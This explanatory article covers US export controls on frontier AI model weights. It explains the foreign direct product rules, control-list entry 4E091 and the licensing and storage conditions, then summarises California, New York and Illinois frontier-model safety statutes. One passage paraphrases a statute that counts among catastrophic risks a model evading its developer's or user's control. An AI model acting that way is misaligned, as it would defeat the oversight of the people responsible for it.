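# US export controls on frontier model weights and their reach over training abroad

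## How US export law reaches items outside the United States

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software and technical knowledge out of a country. The United States has applied them for decades to weapons and to civilian products with military uses, and since October 2022 it has used them to limit China's access to the chips used to train advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2025 the US Commerce Department extended them to model weights, the numbers an AI model learns in training. The new rule covered the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private. The department claimed authority over these weights even when a foreign company had trained the model abroad, because the company had used chips that already fell under US law.

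The US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but the rule stayed in the regulations until the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it on 19 November 2026. In the replacement rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS stated that it had never enforced the framework. Between those dates, the department had applied export law to models through a letter of 12 June 2026, which required licences before two models from the US developer Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, could go to any foreign person. The replacement rule then moved the emphasis to chips and to computing power that customers rent from data centres abroad.

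California, New York and Illinois have statutes that place safety duties on developers of frontier models, and some observers look to export law to reach foreign developers whom those statutes miss. Whether export law can do so depends on rules that BIS developed around machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors, and especially on the reach of those rules abroad. They can cover a product after it has left the United States, and sometimes one that has never been there.

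### The statute, the regulations and the control list

BIS works mainly under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The Act makes it US policy to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, and exports whose restriction would significantly further US foreign policy. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) also cites the Act as directing the bureau to control items that could contribute to hostile military programmes or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, or undermine human rights.

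The detailed rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations, as reproduced at CustomsMobile, cover purely civilian items as well as items with both civil and military or terrorist applications, although people often call everything they cover "dual-use". For example, a box of pencils made in Ohio is subject to the EAR, even though almost nobody needs permission to post one to Portugal.

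*Part 734* of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which sets their scope, treats jurisdiction and licensing as separate steps. An item that is "subject to the EAR" falls within the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what the recipient will do with it. Part 734 describes how far BIS has exercised its legal authority and expressly does not address how far that authority extends, a distinction that matters when BIS applies the rules to something new.

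Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a five-character code and describes a class of items, often by technical thresholds. The first character gives the field, such as 3 for electronics or 4 for computers. The second gives the type of item, such as A for finished hardware, D for software or E for technology, which in the EAR means technical know-how. Entry 3A090 covers high-performance chips of the sort used to train AI models, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Entries also give reasons for control, which exporters check against the destination to see whether they need a licence. Items with no entry, such as pencils, are classified as EAR99 and seldom need a licence.

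A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction. A licence exception is a standing permission, so a sender who meets its written conditions may ship without applying. When a sender has to apply, BIS reviews the application under a published policy. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant has to persuade BIS to grant a licence it would otherwise be expected to refuse. For advanced chips, BIS (2023) set a presumption of denial for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. It set a presumption of approval for other destinations where a licence was required. The presumption of approval did not apply to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever they operated. These restricted-country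 companies appear throughout the chip rules.

### Export, reexport, transfer and deemed export

Four kinds of movement fall under the EAR, and a laptop can illustrate them all.

| Term | Meaning in the EAR | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner | A shop in Oregon posts a laptop to a customer in Spain |
| Reexport | Sending an item that is subject to the EAR between two foreign countries, physically or electronically | The Spanish customer sells the laptop to a buyer in Morocco |
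| In-country transfer | A change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country | The Spanish customer gives the laptop to a neighbour instead |
| Deemed export | Release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | An engineer in Oregon shows a Spanish colleague the laptop's confidential circuit design |

A deemed export counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so the law treats the engineer as having exported to Spain. The concept covers source code, which programmers read and write, but not object code, which machines run. For AI, the important words in the table are "in any manner", because they cover file uploads as well as physical shipments.

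Whether a shipment counts as an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer can decide the outcome of a license application. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the change applied only to exports from the United States, while reexports and in-country transfers stayed under the presumption of denial. A chip made in Taiwan would have to enter the United States and be exported from there before it could qualify for case-by-case review.

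### Four routes into US jurisdiction

Everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, even goods in transit between two foreign countries. US-origin items remain subject to the EAR wherever they go and however often they change hands.

When a foreign manufacturer builds controlled American parts or software into a product, the whole product becomes subject to the EAR if the American content exceeds a minimum share of its value, which BIS calls the de minimis level. The threshold is usually 25 per cent, but it falls to 10 per cent for exports to Country Groups E:1 and E:2, a short list that includes Iran and Cuba. A German machine worth $100,000 that contains $20,000 of controlled American electronics would therefore be subject to the EAR if shipped to Iran, but not if shipped to Brazil. BIS has abolished the minimum for some products, and a single American chip can be enough to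 bring certain foreign chip-making machines bound for China under the EAR.

The remaining route is the foreign direct product rule. It makes an item produced abroad subject to the EAR because US technology, or equipment derived from US technology, was used to make it, even if the item contains no American parts.

On all four routes, jurisdiction depends on the item, whatever the nationality of its holder. An American server in a data centre in Lyon is subject to the EAR whether its owner is French, Chinese or American, and a French owner who complies with French law must still comply with the EAR. A foreign developer that holds nothing subject to the EAR is therefore mostly outside their reach. Nationality matters later, when BIS decides who needs a licence and who gets one. BIS also has a separate power to regulate some conduct of US persons, such as support for foreign nuclear or missile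 programmes.

### The foreign direct product rule, from sensitive technology to AI chips

The product rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding export controls by manufacturing abroad. Without it, a company could lawfully send American blueprints to a factory in a friendly country, have the product made there, and sell it to a country where the United States would never have allowed it to go. BIS therefore claims jurisdiction over a foreign-made item if it is the immediate product of specified technology or software. It also claims jurisdiction if the item comes from a plant that is itself such a product, or from a plant with a major component that is.

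The foreign direct product rule long predates AI policy, and for most of its history it was narrow. The wording in BIS (2019) extended only to "certain commodities" from such foreign plants. The National Security version of the rule in the current EAR keeps the conditions that limited its scope. The US technology must be sensitive enough to require a written assurance from its recipient, the product must be under national-security controls, and the destination must be in one of a few country groups. An ordinary foreign-made phone component would fail at least one of these tests.

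Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, prompted a much broader version in 2020. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. It added a footnote to Huawei's entries there and wrote an accompanying product rule. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* dates the resulting licence requirement to August 2020. The technology behind the product may now come from a long series of control-list entries, including some at the low end of control, and the product itself need not be on the list. The rule applies if the seller knows that a company with the footnote is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something the company makes or orders.

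BIS soon found other uses for the method. According to *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*, by the training firm Learn Export Compliance, BIS issued product rules for Russia and Belarus in February 2022, less than a day after Russian forces crossed into Ukraine, and in the same year issued a version for Chinese organisations with alleged links to advanced computing and weapons of mass destruction. Earlier in February 2022, BIS (2022) had gathered the existing versions into section 734.9 to make clear that they determine whether an item is subject to the EAR.

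The version that matters most for AI dates from October 2022. BIS had decided to restrict advanced chips, many of which came from factories outside the United States that relied on American software, technology or tools. A control on American shipments alone would not have covered those chips. So, as BIS later explained, it added one product rule for advanced computing items and another for supercomputers. The advanced-chip product rule, section 734.9(h), applies by class of product, whether or not the buyer is on a list. It covers the chips of entry 3A090, the computers of entry 4A090 and a few related items, when either of the two links to US technology is present.

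The advanced computing foreign direct product rule at first applied to items bound for China. In October 2023 BIS extended it to destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except some that also belong to groups of closer partners, and the January 2025 rule extended it worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) called it a major development that BIS had kept the worldwide scope while formally rescinding most of the rest of the January 2025 rule.

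BIS also began to accept a more remote link to US technology. Since December 2024, certain foreign chip-making machines bound for China have been subject to the EAR because they contain a chip made in a plant whose equipment uses specified US technology, even if the machine's maker used none.

### One chip from Taiwan

Suppose a Japanese company designs an AI processor and orders it from a foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) in Taiwan. No American owns, designs or handles the chip, and it contains no American parts.

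The foundry's production line includes an etching machine that is a direct product of US-origin technology from one of the control-list entries named in section 734.9(h). The result is the same whether the machine came from California or from an Asian factory that used the same American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including test equipment, so one such machine is enough to link the foundry's output to US technology.

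The chip must also fit entry 3A090 or a related entry, as a powerful data-centre processor will. A foundry cannot always tell what a customer's chip is for, so BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out procedures for such cases. Under these procedures, when a foundry or packaging company ships an advanced logic chip of the relevant kind, BIS presumes that the chip is a 3A090 data-centre chip unless the company can show otherwise by one of the permitted routes.

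The remaining condition is the destination, and any location in the world now meets it. The chip is therefore subject to US law before it leaves Taiwan. When the foundry ships it to Japan, the shipment counts as a "reexport", even though the chip was never exported from the United States.

The second step is to determine whether the shipment needs a licence. Since November 2026, a shipment to Japan would not need one because of its destination alone. But as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, the foundry needs a licence to ship such a chip to any country if the designer lacks BIS's "approved" or "authorized" status. A Japanese designer can qualify as authorized, but an Israeli designer can't and must obtain approved status instead. If the foundry sends the same chip to Malaysia, it needs a licence because of the destination alone, unless the recipient has its headquarters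 or ultimate parent in the United States.

The controls still apply after delivery. If the Japanese buyer sells its servers to another firm in Japan, the sale is an in-country transfer, and it needs a licence if that firm is a restricted-country company. Later owners may not know which machines were in the Taiwanese factory, so BIS offers a voluntary model certificate in which a supplier can declare that an item would fall under one of the product rules. One commenter on the October 2022 controls complained that only a small group of specialists could fully understand them. BIS disagreed but simplified parts of the text.

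### Model weights and training compute

A law about shipments fits chips well enough but is harder to apply to their most valuable output, trained AI models. A large model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training typically starts from random weights. The computer runs a batch of text or other data through the model, measures how far off its predictions were, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months. Anyone who obtains the finished weights and the code can run the model, adapt it, or train away the restraints its developer put in.

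Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and the result by six:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations. That is just under the 10^26 threshold in 4E091, the control-list entry that the January 2025 rule created for closed weights. Regulators can use such a threshold because developers can estimate the number of operations before training begins, although that number only indirectly measures what the finished model can do.

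BIS could use its control over chips to reach model weights because training with 10^26 operations requires a great many advanced chips, most of them already subject to the EAR. A single chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and in practice manages 40 per cent of that, would need nearly 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand such chips working together would need a little over three months. The model-weights product rule, section 734.9(l), treated the chips as the plant and the weights as its product.

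Moving the weights afterwards is easy by comparison. At two bytes per weight, the 500-billion-weight model takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be copied over a ten-gigabit connection in less than 15 minutes. No shipment passes through a port or customs. The original stays where it was, so its owner may not notice the copy.

Sending controlled weights abroad digitally is an export. Under BIS's general rules for digital transfers, however, sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if it is protected by end-to-end encryption of an approved standard and the sender does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. Handing over the decryption key while knowing that this will release the contents without a required authorisation needs the same authorisation as handing over the contents. Someone who only uses a model over the internet receives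 its answers but neither the weights nor a key, because the weights stay on the server.

The EAR do not cover published technology or software, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and firearm files. Technology or software counts as published when its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, for instance on an open website. Weights published this way were therefore outside the January 2025 rule, which covered only closed weights.

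## Which foreign-trained weights the January 2025 rule claimed, and how

BIS needed an entry on the Commerce Control List to control model weights, and a new foreign direct product rule to reach weights that had never been in the United States. It created both in the January 2025 rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. BIS never enforced the rule, so the only guide to it is its text, which has some gaps and a few contradictions.

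### Entry 4E091

The new entry, 4E091, covered the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS defined parameters as any value that a model learns in training, so the term included both the weights and the biases, which are constants the model adds in its calculations. The entry did not cover the model's design, the code that runs it or the data that trained it. BIS reasoned that a rival could often find the design and code in public or reverse-engineer them, but that they were useless without the weights.

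The letter E in the code classified weights as technology, which made them subject to the rules on deemed exports. Those rules do not apply to object code. If a laboratory in California gave a foreign researcher a copy of controlled weights, that would have counted as an export to the researcher's country, unless an exemption for permanent staff applied.

### Counting the operations

BIS told developers to count every operation in pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. They also had to count all later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a model using a smaller, more specific set of data. They could leave out collecting and selecting the data.

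A technical note to the entry explains the six in the usual formula. When a simple model processes one item of data, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the weights takes four more operations per weight, for a total of six per weight per item. On this count, training for the earlier model with 500 billion weights totals 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold in 4E091. If its developer trains it on another 3.4 trillion tokens, the total passes the threshold and the entry applies.

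Developers can also train a "student" model on text that a "teacher" model has generated. The student can learn a great deal this way with far fewer operations, so developers could easily have used this method to stay below the threshold. BIS therefore added a rule that applied when more than ten per cent of a student's training used unpublished data from a single teacher. The developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the student's total and, if the teacher's weights were closed, the operations used to train the teacher as well.

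Suppose a closed teacher model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and uses another 2 × 10^24 to write training data. A student model then trains for 2 × 10^25 operations, a third of them on that data. The student's own training is only a fifth of the threshold, but its count for 4E091 is 1.12 × 10^26, so the entry covers it. If the teacher's weights were public, the student's count would be 2.2 × 10^25. The note applies equally to a developer's own teacher and someone else's. A foreign company that trained on the output of a rival's closed model would therefore have needed to know the rival's training compute, which the rival might never have disclosed.

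### How published models could raise the threshold

BIS saw little point in controlling a closed model when anyone could download a better one. Note 2 to 4E091 therefore excluded some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A closed model was excluded if its training took fewer operations than a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to match the most advanced published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. The National Law Review described this threshold as rising with published models.

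The threshold in Note 2 can differ from the compute used to train the largest published model. Suppose a closed model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a time when developers could match every published model with less than 10^26. Note 2 does not exclude it, so 4E091 covers its weights. Another company then publishes a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations and beats every earlier published model. If that company trained as efficiently as published methods allow, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26 and 4E091 no longer covers the closed model. If published methods could have produced an equally capable model with 1.5 × 10^26, the threshold rises only to that number, and 4E091 still covers the closed model. If the new model is instead weaker than a smaller published one, the threshold does not change. BIS added that the threshold should not fall as algorithms improve, so a model that had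 been excluded would not be covered again.

Note 2 does not fully fit BIS's argument for it, which was that nobody would bother to steal a closed model less powerful than one they could download. The note compares models by the number of operations used to train them, but BIS observed in the same document that closed developers get more capability from the same computing resources by using secret methods. Such a developer could use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that outperformed every model with published weights, and it would still fall below a threshold of 3 × 10^26. A company could classify its own model, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS for a ruling.

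Note 1 had a separate allowance for companies that build on published weights. They could train those weights further, keep the result private and stay outside 4E091, provided the extra training did not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the number in Note 2, whichever was higher. The preamble, where BIS explains the rule, gives 2 × 10^25 instead. Both figures appear in the Federal Register, so the discrepancy is not resolved by BIS's statement on its web page *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that the Federal Register version would override an advance copy. The figure with legal force is the 2.5 × 10^25 in the control-list entry, which the National Law Review also used. That figure also fits the percentage better, because it is a quarter of 10^26, so the percentage takes over exactly when the number in Note 2 passes 10^26.

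The following cases assume that the number in Note 2 is still below 10^26 and that the developer keeps the new weights private.

| Published model | Further training | Total | Does 4E091 apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24 | 5.8 × 10^25 | No, the total is below 10^26 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | No, the total is below 10^26, although the extra training exceeds the limit |
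| 9 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^25 | 1.14 × 10^26 | No, the extra training is within the limit |
| 5 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^24, then 6 × 10^25 | 1.18 × 10^26 | Yes |

The allowance therefore matters only for models whose total reaches 10^26. It would have grown over time as the threshold in Note 2 rose. At a threshold of 3 × 10^26, a developer could have added up to 7.5 × 10^25 operations, and the rule would no longer have covered the model in the last row.

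In January 2025 BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it is unclear whether one existed by November 2026. One candidate is Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI. According to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026), xAI trained it on about 200,000 graphics processors, and Musk confirmed in February 2026 that the company would release it openly. If each processor performed 10^15 operations a second at 40 per cent efficiency, the cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about two weeks.

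Even so, releasing Grok 3 would probably not have changed the threshold in Note 2. The research organisation Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the most capable published models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Grok 3 dates from February 2025, so by 2026 the most advanced published model was very likely a newer one, and matching it may well have taken fewer operations than training Grok 3 did.

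### Section 734.9(l), clause by clause

Entry 4E091 on its own would have covered weights inside the United States and US-origin weights abroad. Section 734.9(l), the model-weights product rule, extended US jurisdiction to weights that a company trained in another country.

The section applied only to weights classified under 4E091. It did not cover a foreign model's weights if the model fell below the threshold or its developer had published them.

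The weights also had to come from a complete plant, or a "major component" of a plant, located outside the United States. The plant was a factory in earlier product rules, but here it was a data centre, and BIS said in the preamble that it would consider chips, servers and other electronic equipment major components. The section set no minimum share of covered chips, so a cluster that mixed them with others could have qualified as long as the covered chips were essential to the training run.

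The equipment had to be subject to the EAR and fit one of nine control-list entries for advanced chips and for the computers and other products that contain them. Who owned the equipment and whether it was made in the US or abroad did not matter. Weights trained entirely on chips outside US jurisdiction would have been outside it too. BIS considered such training unlikely at this scale because it had found that many foreign developers of advanced models were using, or meant to use, chips made directly with US technology.

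The last condition was the destination, which could be anywhere in the world. The chip rule in section 734.9(h) also applies worldwide, but it requires "knowledge" of where the item is going. BIS left that requirement out of the rule for weights, though a knowledge requirement has little effect when every destination qualifies.

Note 7 to the section extended the rule to foreign weights that someone had trained further or altered by techniques such as fine-tuning and quantisation. Quantisation stores each weight with less precision. At half a byte per weight instead of two, a one-terabyte model shrinks to 250 gigabytes and still does much the same job. Without the note, a holder might have argued that the smaller file was a new item. BIS also ensured that controlled weights would have remained subject to the EAR if someone took them to a different cluster and fine-tuned them on chips outside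 US jurisdiction.

### From an etching machine to a set of weights

For example, suppose the Japanese company installs 30,000 of its chips from Taiwan in a data centre in Osaka. The chips are subject to the EAR because of the foundry's etching machine. The company uses them to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and keeps the weights private.

The servers contain chips that are subject to the EAR, so the data centre counts as a plant under section 734.9(l), and the weights it produces are also subject to the EAR. This is true even though no American has owned or handled anything involved except perhaps the etching machine. It would still be true if the company's engineers had written all the software themselves and trained only on Japanese text.

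Earlier product rules also depended on the technology behind a factory's machines, but in section 734.9(l) BIS built one product rule on top of another. Under the chip rule, the etching machine has to be a direct product of listed US technology, though it need not itself be subject to the EAR. Under the rule for weights, the equipment in the data centre did have to be subject to the EAR, and a foreign-made chip usually got that status from the chip rule. The weights rule therefore extended control from US technology and the machines based on it, through the chips those machines made, to large closed models trained on those chips.

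BIS's decision to extend the chip rule to the whole world therefore also brought more foreign-trained weights under control. Until January 2025, a chip that went from Taiwan to Japan was generally outside the chip rule, because Japan was not among its destinations. Without the extension, weights trained on such a chip would not have been covered unless the chip was subject to the EAR for another reason, such as having been shipped from the United States. It is less clear how the wider rule applied to chips already delivered, because the test in section 734.9(h) is where an item is "destined", and those chips had already arrived.

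Most product rules, including the one for chips, can also apply to the direct products of US technology or software, whatever equipment made them. BIS left this criterion out of section 734.9(l), which made the rule for weights narrower than its predecessors in that respect. It would not have covered a model trained with American software on chips outside US jurisdiction.

### When a licence was needed

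Section 742.6(a)(13) required a licence to export or reexport 4E091 weights, or to transfer them within a country, and it applied to every destination. Jurisdiction alone did not create a licence requirement, as BIS noted in the preamble. The Japanese company needed no US permission to train or use the model. BIS placed no new restriction on selling access over the internet, including through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

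It is less clear how BIS would have judged license applications. Section 734.9(l) refers to section 742.6(b)(10), but that paragraph sets the policy for chips, including quotas for most countries. The policy for weights is in section 742.6(b)(14), under which BIS presumed denial if the end user or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the listed allies. BIS set no policy for other end users.

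The preamble is also inconsistent. In one passage BIS announces a presumption of denial for "every license application" involving these weights, but on the next page it announces a presumption of approval for listed allies and of denial for all other destinations. The law firm Wiley followed the later passage in its client note *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. That reading is more plausible, since it fits section 742.6(b)(14) and the rule's general design. However, the preamble refers to destinations, while the regulation refers to the end user's headquarters. A Kenyan company's data centre in Paris is in a listed country, but under the regulation its application would have faced a presumption of denial.

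Most transfers among allies would never have reached that stage, because BIS created a licence exception for them called Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA. It was the only exception available for 4E091. The list of allies had 19 names, counting the United States itself:

- in Europe: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom;
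- elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

BIS chose the destinations on its list because their governments had taken steps to prevent diversion and they had the companies and institutions to put advanced models to good use. Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and Poland were not on the list.

To receive weights under the exception, a company or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in a listed country. The company could then hold the weights anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, as long as the facility met certain security standards.

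| What the Japanese company does with its weights | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Keeps them in Osaka and sells API access worldwide | No licence |
| Sends a copy to a French company's secure data centre in France | Licence exception AIA |
| Sends a copy to a French company's secure data centre in Kenya | Licence exception AIA |
| Sends a copy to a Kenyan company's data centre in France | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
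| Sends a copy to a Brazilian company in Brazil | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Sends a copy to a French company's data centre in China | Licence needed; the preamble points to denial, while section 742.6(b)(14) sets no presumption |
| Publishes them on an open website | Outside the EAR |

The last row is odd beside the others because the company could not give its weights to one customer in Brazil but could publish them for everyone, including that customer and every buyer in China. BIS accepted this as a consequence of exempting published weights and promised to keep monitoring the risk.

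Deemed exports had their own exemption. A company with its headquarters or parent in a listed ally could share controlled weights with its permanent regular employees of any nationality without a licence under the worldwide requirement. Without the exemption, an American laboratory would have needed a licence for much of its foreign staff. The exemption also covered deemed reexports, which occur when someone abroad releases technology to a national of a third country. A company in Singapore, by contrast, would have needed a licence before it showed controlled weights to an Indian engineer on its own payroll. The exemption did not cover contractors or visiting researchers who fell outside the definition of a permanent employee, and it did not lift the separate anti-terrorism controls on 4E091, which concerned Iran, North Korea and Syria.

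### The storage conditions

The exception's security standards applied even within allied countries. Its opening sentence covered chips, and related software and technology, sent to companies in those countries. Only a later paragraph covered weights, and it required them to be stored in a facility that met US government standards. A French developer that trained a model near Paris and copied the weights to its own servers in Milan would have made a reexport. To do so without a licence, it would have needed a facility in Milan that met those standards.

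AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, reproduces the security standards. They required the security controls that the US government associates with FedRAMP High, its strictest baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

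The operator also had to store the weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. It had to work out the outbound data rate that each connection to the weights needed for its legitimate purpose, and cap the connection at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the full weights within six months, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow, well-defined API. For a one-terabyte model, the threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home broadband line, so the API requirement would have applied to almost any useful connection.

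The security standards also required the operator to vet everyone with unescorted access to the data centre. It had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a D:5 country, and look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based there. Operators had until 15 January 2026 to meet the standards, eight months longer than they had for most of the rule. The text of the exception was still in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, in August 2026.

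### The warning to cloud providers

Many developers train models on rented computers. When training ends, the provider gives the weights to the customer. If both are in the United States, nothing has been exported, but the customer could then send the weights to a parent company abroad within minutes.

BIS addressed this by adding to its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which lists red flags that a sale may end in a violation. Red flag 28 concerned anyone who provided computing services to help train a 4E091 model for a company that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, outside the listed allies. BIS saw a substantial risk that the weights would then be exported to a destination that required a licence. If they were exported without one, the provider would have aided and abetted the violation. The provider was therefore meant to ask whether the customer intended to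 export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to obtain one.

For example, the US subsidiary of a Brazilian company might rent a cluster in Virginia and train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Neither training the model nor delivering the weights to the subsidiary in the United States requires a licence. Sending the weights on to São Paulo does, and the application would face a presumption of denial. The cloud provider has to raise the question of that export even though it will play no part in it.

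BIS's explanation of the red flag concerns US providers with data centres in the United States, where the weights would be subject to the EAR anyway, but the red flag's wording is not limited to them. A provider in Frankfurt with chips subject to the EAR would have had reason to ask the same question, because section 734.9(l) covered the weights its customers trained. The guidance did not require providers to measure each customer's training run, and a provider that sees only how many chips a customer has rented, and for how long, can make no more than a rough estimate of the run's size.

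BIS also used 4E091 in its terms for exporting chips. A company that received advanced chips under the AIA exception had to certify that it would not, without authorisation, rent them to certain customers for training a 4E091 model. The ban covered any customer that was located or headquartered outside the listed allies, or whose parent was headquartered outside them. Data-centre operators with BIS's approved status accepted a similar ban. They also agreed not to train such a model themselves outside those countries, although they could fine-tune one using no more than 25 per cent of the operations used in its original training. These conditions let BIS restrict training directly, whereas the control on weights took effect only once a model existed and someone wanted to move it.

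### Why BIS reached for training abroad

BIS started with the harm that misuse of an advanced model could cause, citing assessments by US intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security that AI could make it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons and could support cyberattacks. Developers build in safeguards against such uses, but someone who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily than someone who uses the model through an API. BIS also pointed out that a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once could keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

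BIS then argued that this risk applied "with equal force" to weights produced abroad with US technology. A model from Osaka would help a weapons programme as much as an equally capable one from San Francisco. BIS said the product rule was meant to reduce the chance that US technology would contribute to models that ended up with malicious actors. This extends the reasoning behind the product rules for chips to the models trained on those chips.

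BIS set the threshold at 10^26 because, it wrote, models below that level were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models to significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. BIS acknowledged that training compute was a proxy for what a model could do and offered to consider better measures. It judged that the benefits of published weights to small companies, independent researchers and governments outweighed the risks for the time being, partly because the best published models were then weaker than the best closed ones.

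BIS also wanted to give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread more widely, so it sought to keep the most advanced weights in secure places. Unlike the state safety statutes, the rule did not require developers to test their models or report on them, so a foreign developer could have complied fully by leaving its weights where they were.

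BIS's case for including foreign training depended on its claim that many foreign organisations were training advanced models, or planned to, on chips made directly with US technology. BIS did not name these organisations or estimate how many were close to using 10^26 operations, so the preamble does not show how many foreign models the product rule would have covered when the rule was written.

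## The view that export law reaches developers whom safety statutes miss

A legislature can normally regulate a foreign AI developer only if the developer has some connection to the legislature's territory, such as an office, staff or customers there. A developer that dislikes the rules can break that connection by closing the office and blocking local users. It loses a market but can keep training models.

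The model-weights product rule relied on the supply of chips instead, so it could cover a developer's weights even if the developer had no customers in the United States or anywhere else. To avoid the rule, a developer would have had to find tens of thousands of advanced chips outside US jurisdiction, which is far harder than blocking visitors from California. This reach matters because a developer can stay out of the American market and still put Americans at risk, for example if its model helps someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers.

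### Whom the three state statutes cover

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) described it as probably the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. New York and Illinois later adopted very similar definitions.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is any person who has trained such a model or begun to. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A laboratory with no revenue of its own can therefore qualify as large if its affiliates earned more than that amount.

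Large developers carry most of the duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents.

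These definitions do not depend on where the developer is. SB 53 has no clause on territorial scope, and to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, who need not be in California. Under general US law, however, California's courts cannot hear a case against a developer from outside the state unless that developer has a meaningful connection with California. Selling the model to Californians would usually be enough.

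The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. A foreign developer can come under the Act if its model is offered or used in New York. A large developer must file a disclosure statement with the state, naming its main owners and contacts, before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model there. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* noted that California's law has no clause limiting its scope to models with a link to the state. It suggested that New York's clause could protect the Act against a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause,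 a constitutional doctrine that limits how far a state may burden interstate trade.

Illinois used both approaches. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with many duties starting in 2028. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in Illinois. The duties to publish a framework and pay for a yearly independent audit have no such wording, so their reach depends on general law, as in California.

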